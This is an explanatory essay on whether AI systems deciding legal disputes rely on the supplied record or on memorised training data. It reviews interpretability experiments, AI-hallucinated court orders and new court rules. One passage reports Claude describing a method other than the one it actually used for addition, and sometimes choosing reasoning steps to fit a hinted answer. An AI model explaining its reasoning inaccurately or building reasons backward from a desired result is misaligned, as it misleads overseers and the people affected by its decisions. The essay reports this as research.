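Suppose there are only two activations, with values h = (5, −10), and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The position along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −5. To move it to 6, the researcher adds 11 times u to h, which gives h′ = (11.6, −1.2). In the experiment, setting the position to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made it follow its memory.

The researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position by hand. The trained model then passed 83% of the items, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction. The same direction also worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which passed 73% without any training on the task. The direction failed completely in the version without instruction training unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral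 7B.

Changing one number per prompt reliably changed which answer appeared, which is stronger evidence than a probe could give. The direction also worked in a model without the special training, so it is less likely that the training created it. The direction works like a switch between two answers the model can already produce, and it contains neither the remembered capital nor the supplied one.

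A legal decision rarely offers a simple choice between a remembered answer and one stated in the prompt. Minder and colleagues report that the models followed the prompt better when it stated the answer outright than when it changed only one step. In their arithmetic task, a passage might say that (5 + 1)/2 equals 7, or only that 5 + 1 equals 8 and leave the division to the model. A statute that allows 21 days is like the second passage, because the model must still work out whether this landlord was late. The switch also doesn't distinguish between sources within the prompt. It might show that the model was relying on the file, but not whether it had taken the limit from the statute or from the losing party's brief.

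### Two remembered facts in one answer

Recall can take more than one step, and a model can reason with facts it remembers as well as with the materials it is given. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The prompt does not mention Texas, so the model had to supply both the state and its capital from memory.

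The researchers traced the steps by replacing the feed-forward part of the model with an approximation built from 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that occurs on relatively few inputs and often matches a recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. In this graph, "Dallas" strengthened "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" strengthened "Austin". A second path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", as if the model had also memorised the pairing.

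Because the graph describes the approximation, the researchers checked it against the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step, Texas, therefore affected the answer.

The same thing could happen with law. A model deciding whether a noncompete agreement binds a worker in Oakland could recall that Oakland is in California and that California voids almost all such agreements. It would have reasoned in two steps and still taken the rule from its weights. So signs of reasoning inside a model are not evidence that it used the statute it was given.

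Lindsey and colleagues also found features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Claude declined to answer by default, but features for well-known people, such as Michael Jordan, suppressed that default. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess. The same mistake sometimes occurs without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. A familiar case name might lead a model to invent a holding in the same way. Similar features could also help detect whether a model recognises an anonymised case.

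Some of the findings also concern the reasons a model gives for its answer. Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. When given a harder problem with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. A court would want to detect whether a model had similarly chosen its legal reasons to fit an outcome it remembered.

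The method is far from ready for that. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful examples. The graphs also take the model's attention values as given, so they can show what happens to information once it has arrived, but not why attention brought the limit from the statute instead of the brief.

### Twenty-six legal factors

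In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) applied probes to 26 legal factors, such as a signed confidentiality agreement or a lack of security measures. The factors come from CATO, a 1990s system for teaching legal argument, and are of the same kind as those in the trade secret problems that GPT-5 and Qwen3 had to solve.

Real cases usually contain several factors, so the researchers had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about one factor. In one passage, a biotechnology company keeps its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. Two other models checked the labels, and people agreed with them on 217 of 220 randomly chosen passages. The collection has 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. The researchers trained the probes on roughly half of the passages and tested them on the rest.

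The researchers ran the passages through three small open models, recorded the activations at three layers and averaged them over each passage. Probes using all the activations at the best of the three layers reached an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random passage with the factor above a random one without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

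They also asked whether a few features would be enough. They took the candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The AUCs in the table are averages over the 26 factors at the middle layer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers examined | 7, 14 and 21 of 28 | 9, 18 and 27 of 36 | 6, 13 and 20 of 26 |
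| Features available per layer | 32,768 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| AUC with five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| AUC with the best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| AUC with the five best features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

The best single feature for a factor could be at any of the three depths, and another layer often had one almost as good. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers also repeated the selection on resampled passages. The set of five features chosen for each factor stayed reasonably stable for 22 of the 26 factors and varied within a small group of features for the other four.

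The results show that the activations contain enough information to identify the factors, but they are weaker evidence that the models represent the legal ideas. A classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, with no language model, also separated the passages almost perfectly. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting phrases like "no access controls". Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest testing passages that keep the wording but change its legal meaning, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

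The study didn't intervene on any activations or have the models decide any cases, so it can't show whether a decision would depend on any of the factors. The natural next experiment, which the study proposes, is to suppress or amplify a feature and see whether the model's output changes.

Suppressing a feature to see whether the verdict changes would be harder to interpret if the feature tracked more than one fact. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single indicator both that competitors could have reverse-engineered a product and that the defendant had actually done so. If suppressing it changed a verdict, the researcher would not know which fact had mattered, and a court would treat the two very differently.

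### From one sentence to a case record

A 300-page record with 300 words per page contains 90,000 words, or about 118,000 tokens. At that length, a single ordinary attention head has about seven billion attention values, compared with 33,264 for all the heads together in the iPhone experiment. A model with 32 layers has nearly 3.8 million combinations of layer and token to patch, and testing each separately at one second per run would take 44 days. Faster approximations can pick out promising places, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, so the researcher patches only those. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method would have to improve to handle thousands.

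More computing power would not remove every difficulty. If the file repeats the statute's limit, patching one copy may not change the answer, just as deleting one copy may not. Averaging activations, as Zhang and Ashley did, would obscure a decisive sentence, because a sentence of 30 tokens makes up only about 0.025% of the average in a record of 118,000 tokens.

Reasoning models write a long text before the verdict, and that text may already state the limit. Intervening at the final token would then be too late to show where the number came from. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three features in a model's 13th layer only while the model was writing its reasoning. A legal test could also intervene during the reasoning, at the point where the limit first appears.

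Such a test would need a prediction that could fail. For a deposit returned on day 25, patching the 30-day limit into a run with the 21-day statute should change the verdict from "late" to "on time". For a deposit returned on day 35, the same patch should leave the verdict at "late", because the deposit is late under both limits. A patch from a reworded statute that still allows 21 days should also have no effect. If the verdict changed in all three cases, the patches would probably have disturbed the calculation or made the model favour landlords in general. The result should also hold for other dates, wordings and disputes.

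So far, this tells the researcher little more than changing the number in the statute would. There is more reason to examine the activations when the file and the model's memory both contain the 21-day limit, which will be common when the materials are correct. Changing the statute would then create a conflict between the two that wasn't in the original case. Blocking every route from the statute to the verdict isn't conclusive either, because the model might use the remembered limit only when it can't use the supplied one.

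The researcher would have to find where the limit in the file and the remembered limit each enter the model's calculation, then change them one at a time without changing the prompt. If changing the limit from the file reversed the verdict and changing the remembered one did not, the decision came from the file. The Dallas experiment changed a remembered step in this way, but it tested a fact with one obvious intermediate link, and the prompt included no document that could conflict with the model's memory.

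## Why does the source of the answer matter when AI writes a decision?

A decision can reach the right result and still break the rules on what a court may rely on. American courts developed most of these rules for human decision-makers who used material the parties had not seen or law from the wrong jurisdiction.

### What the law requires of a decision

A court must decide the facts from the record, except for indisputable facts that Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets it accept without proof. In *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), a state commission had ordered a telephone company to refund its customers, based partly on price trends that the commission had looked up itself and never put in evidence. The US Supreme Court reversed the order. Justice Benjamin Cardozo objected that the company could not find out which facts the commission had used.

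The parties must also be able to answer what is used against them. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had relied partly on a confidential section of a report that the defence had never seen. A landlord is in a similar position if he loses because a model partly memorised a news story about him during training. He can't rebut the story, and if the model is commercial, he probably can't find out that it affected the decision.

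A court has to take the law from the right source. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), a passing train had injured a man walking on a path beside the track in Pennsylvania. The railroad argued that Pennsylvania's courts treated people on such paths as trespassers. The lower federal courts thought they didn't need to decide whether that was true because they could apply the general common law. The Supreme Court held that a federal court deciding a question of state law must follow that state's own law, including its judges' decisions. A model makes the same mistake as the lower courts if it fills a gap with the most common rule in its training data instead of the law of the state in question.

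Finally, judges have to give reasons. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who issues an injunction or restraining order to state why. Rule 52 requires a judge who tries a case without a jury to state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Neither rule expressly requires the stated reasons to be the real ones, though they would be of little use to the losing party otherwise. The law is stricter with government agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency acted on. An appeals court, by contrast, can uphold a trial judge's correct result on other grounds that the record supports. If a model made up the reasons afterwards, that would therefore be a more serious legal defect in an agency's decision, such as one on disability benefits, than in a trial court's judgment.

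### How a good average hides a bad court

Doyle and Tucker found that models did worse on minority rules than on majority rules. Suppose a model is right in 95% of disputes under majority rules and 75% under minority rules, and that 90% of the questions in a benchmark use majority rules. The benchmark reports

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%

In a state with the minority rule, the model is 75% accurate, so a court there should expect 250 wrong decisions in every thousand rather than the 70 that the benchmark score implies. Adding more minority rules to the benchmark would lower the overall score only slowly, and the model would still score 90% if they made up a quarter of the questions. The court needs to know the model's accuracy under its own state's rule, which the benchmark's publisher would have to report separately.

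This problem can arise in most states, because even a state that usually follows the majority rule may follow a minority rule on some questions. California does so on noncompete agreements, and Virginia does so on claims by accident victims who were partly at fault.

The 75% is itself an average. In the deposit example, the statute allows 21 days, but the model sometimes uses a remembered 30-day rule. Suppose the court hears 1,000 disputes. In 400 of them, the landlord paid between day 22 and day 30, so the two rules give different results. In the other 600, the rules give the same result, the model is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes hurt landlords and tenants equally often. The table breaks down the 250 wrong decisions.

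| Date of payment | Disputes | Wrongly decided against the tenant | Wrongly decided against the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules give the same result | 600 | 15 | 15 |
| Day 22 to day 30 | 400 | 220 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 235 | 15 |

When the result depends on the state's own rule, the model is right only 45% of the time. Every mistake hurts the tenant, because every landlord who paid in that window was late. If the legislature had shortened the deadline to protect tenants, the model would in effect cancel the reform in more than half of the disputes it was meant to change.

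Ordinary safeguards against error don't help much when a model answers from memory. If three judges each have a 75% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 84% of the time. But three runs of the same model share the same memory, so their errors are not independent. Suppose each run has a 45% chance of being right in the disputes from day 22 to day 30. A majority vote of three runs lowers this to about 43%, while raising accuracy in the other disputes from 95% to 99%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to nearly 77%, but the tenants whose cases depend on the local rule do slightly worse. An appeal to a second copy of the model would have the same weakness.

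### Orders that judges signed

Judges have already issued orders containing material that came from AI tools. The best-documented example is an order that US District Judge Henry Wingate issued on July 20, 2025, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. It temporarily blocked Mississippi's H.B. 1193, a 2025 law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges.

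*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that an appeals court later found in that order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It claimed, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the statute, including "critical race theory", that don't appear there. It also cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record and, the appeals court thought, might not exist.

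The state pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order. *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reported that he called the errors "clerical" and ruled that he had no obligation to explain them. He did explain them after Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the inaccuracies in a letter. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to synthesise public information on the docket, and that the court had issued an early draft by mistake. By "clerical" he meant that the errors did not concern the core legal reasoning or the judgment.

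This amounts to a claim that the decision would have been the same without the invented material. When the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard the case, one of its judges asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

On October 22, 2026, the panel set aside the injunction that had followed the first order and sent the case to a different judge. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reprints much of the reasoning. The panel noted that Wingate had cut the invented facts but had not explained why the order should stand without them, and it expected him to have difficulty putting his earlier view out of mind.

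Cutting a passage from a finished order can't show that the decision never depended on it, because the author already knows the result and can keep it. Someone has to decide the case again without the invented material, and reassigning it to a new judge roughly does this. That judge may still reach the same result, since the panel did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. The injunction had been in force for about 14 months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing before the law could take effect.

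The replacement order still cited a nonexistent decision of another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had questioned this citation in July 2025. A passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) confirms that the injunction nevertheless incorporated the replacement order by reference.

The panel most harshly criticized Wingate's legal analysis, which it blamed on the judge "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". The panel was speculating about the AI, since Wingate had acknowledged using it only in the early draft of the first order. The case therefore isn't evidence that a model wrote the legal analysis in the injunction. Catharina Haynes, one of the three judges, joined only the final paragraph, which set aside the injunction and reassigned the case.

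An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports this without naming the judge or describing the dispute, so it's unclear whether the citations affected the result.

A Georgia trial court refused a new trial to a defendant convicted of murder, and the state's chief justice counted at least five nonexistent cases in the order. At least five more citations were to real cases that did not support the point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) traces the citations to the draft that the prosecutor had submitted, so the judge seems to have received them in the case materials. The court relied too much on those materials, and an instruction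 to decide only from the file would not have prevented the error.

### Invented cases, misdescribed cases and invented facts

People call all of these errors hallucinations, but they have different causes, and memory explains some of them better than others.

An invented case can't be something the model memorised, because no such case was in the training data. It usually contains real parts, though. In an opinion of February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) recalled *Varghese*, a fictional decision against China Southern Airlines that a brief had cited. The supposed panel included Patrick Higginbotham, a real Fifth Circuit judge who sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit, and the citation led to a different case. The weights supplied a plausible judge and the form of a citation, but there was no judgment to recall. (Lawyers have since discussed *Varghese* so often that a newer model may well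 have memorised it.)

When a model cites a real case for a point the opinion doesn't support, the error is harder to explain. The model may have misremembered the holding, misread an opinion in the prompt, or copied a false description from a brief. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a September 2026 order covered in National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*, a man representing himself had described one holding as the opposite of what the court decided. If a researcher could repeat the request with the full opinion in the prompt and the error disappeared, faulty recall would be the likely cause. If the error persisted, the model would probably have misread the text.

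Invented facts are the weakest evidence that a model answered from memory. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court held the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him over a murder-appeal brief containing what the court called "false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). Aarons had given ChatGPT the trial transcript and other case papers, according to a Ukrainian news report (24tv.ua, *Адвоката покарали за використання фальшивих свідчень від ChatGPT*). He said the transcript was accurate enough and that the problems arose after he uploaded it.

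The witnesses did not exist, so the model can't have remembered their testimony. It may instead have learned in training what police officers usually say at murder trials and written something similar. It invented the testimony even though it had been given the record. The phrase "critical race theory" in the Mississippi order may also have come from training, since it was common in debates about such laws in other states. But Perplexity also searches the web, so the phrase may have come from a page it retrieved. Nobody can tell which source it came from without the clerk's prompt and the search results.

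Aarons argued that he had only misdescribed real precedents, not invented any. Justice Shannon Bacon saw no meaningful difference, because a lawyer breaks the duty of honesty to the court either way. That is right as a matter of professional conduct, but the distinction matters for preventing the errors, because a program can check that a case exists, while someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point.

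Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. Of these, 1,264 were from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. In 933 (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. These figures mostly concern filings by lawyers and litigants, not judges' decisions, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI.

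The count is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) reported that six American courts issued opinions noting false citations or quotations on a single Friday in March 2026. The post adds that courts miss many such errors or notice them without comment, and that many trial court rulings never reach the legal databases. Wider use of AI and closer checking by opponents could explain much of the growth. The results of *Who Checks the Citations?* give no reason to think that newer models have offset that growth.

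### The case for AI judges and the case against

Supporters of AI adjudication can accept all of this and reply that the errors came from careless use of the tools. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should judge an AI judge by its opinions. If expert evaluators find them as persuasive as human judges' opinions, he saw no good reason to reject the system because of how it works inside. After testing Claude on the Supreme Court's cases, Unikowsky thought it could already do a justice's job. An AI judge could also be cheap and fast, which matters to people who wait months for a ruling on a small claim or can't afford to bring a claim at all.

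Volokh's test would catch some errors of memory. An expert on landlord and tenant law would notice if an opinion applied a 30-day deadline in a state that allows 21. But if a model recalled something damaging about a party and then wrote a sound opinion from the evidence, the evaluators would have nothing to object to. Whether this matters depends on whether a fair hearing is valuable only because it tends to produce correct results. *Gardner* suggests that American law requires more than a correct result, because the Supreme Court set aside the sentence without finding that the confidential information was false.

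Not all objections to AI deciding cases depend on whether it answers from memory. In his year-end report for 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that AI relies largely on existing information, which can inform decisions about how the law should develop but can't make them. He also wrote that a shaking hand or a change in tone may matter when a judge assesses a defendant's sincerity at sentencing. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A model can't go to prison or lose its home, so their objection would hold even for a model that used only the record.

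The National Law Review article on the Mississippi case goes further and advises lawyers not to use generative AI at all. The incidents don't support advice that broad. They show what can happen when nobody checks a draft, but they provide no comparison with checked drafts or with the error rate of clerks working without AI.

Human judges also use information they should ignore. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges hypothetical cases and showed some of the judges information they were legally required to disregard, such as what one side had demanded in settlement talks. The information often affected their decisions, though in some scenarios the judges managed to set it aside. In Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the law more closely than human judges did.

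This is a strong reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal judge. A fair comparison would give people and models the same case files, under both majority and minority rules, and nobody has yet published one on any scale. It would also have to measure how the errors are distributed. Judges forget and misremember different things, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a court system, and appeals can correct them. If every court in a state used the same model, the same remembered rule could affect all of their decisions.

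On the other hand, a model is easier to test than a judge. A researcher can run a model a hundred times on the same case with one fact changed, and it won't remember the earlier runs, which is impossible with a judge. But researchers can do this only if the court keeps the model, the prompt and the documents, and lets someone run the test.

### What court rules ask for

Most of the new rules concern what lawyers file. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals adopted Rule 1.17 in early 2026. According to the tracker Legal AI Governance, the rule requires whoever is responsible for a document to verify the accuracy of every part that generative AI created or changed. SUD.UA's *В США суд Оклахомы ввел правила использования ИИ* reported that a party that breaks the rule can lose the right to have an issue considered on appeal. Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification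 Rules* (2026) describes similar rules in two of the state's county courts. A federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma also requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and name the tool.

Demir reports a Texas proposal to treat a signature on a filing as a statement that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

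Fewer rules deal with AI in judges' own work. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The federal judiciary's July 2025 interim guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. After the Mississippi order, Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently. His clerks also now print all the cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft.

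None of these rules requires a test of whether a decision depends on the record. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it classes as high-risk those systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It sets requirements for their accuracy, documentation and human oversight, but it doesn't specify tests with altered facts or rules.

Checking citations is still worthwhile. Wingate's new procedure would very probably have caught the nonexistent Fourth Circuit case, because the clerks could not have printed it. It is less suited to catching errors when the citations are correct. If a model cites the 21-day statute correctly and then finds that a landlord who paid on day 25 was on time, a careful clerk will notice. But some laws require a landlord to act within a "reasonable time". If the model relied on another state's cases to decide what is reasonable and cited only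 the local statute, every citation would pass the check.
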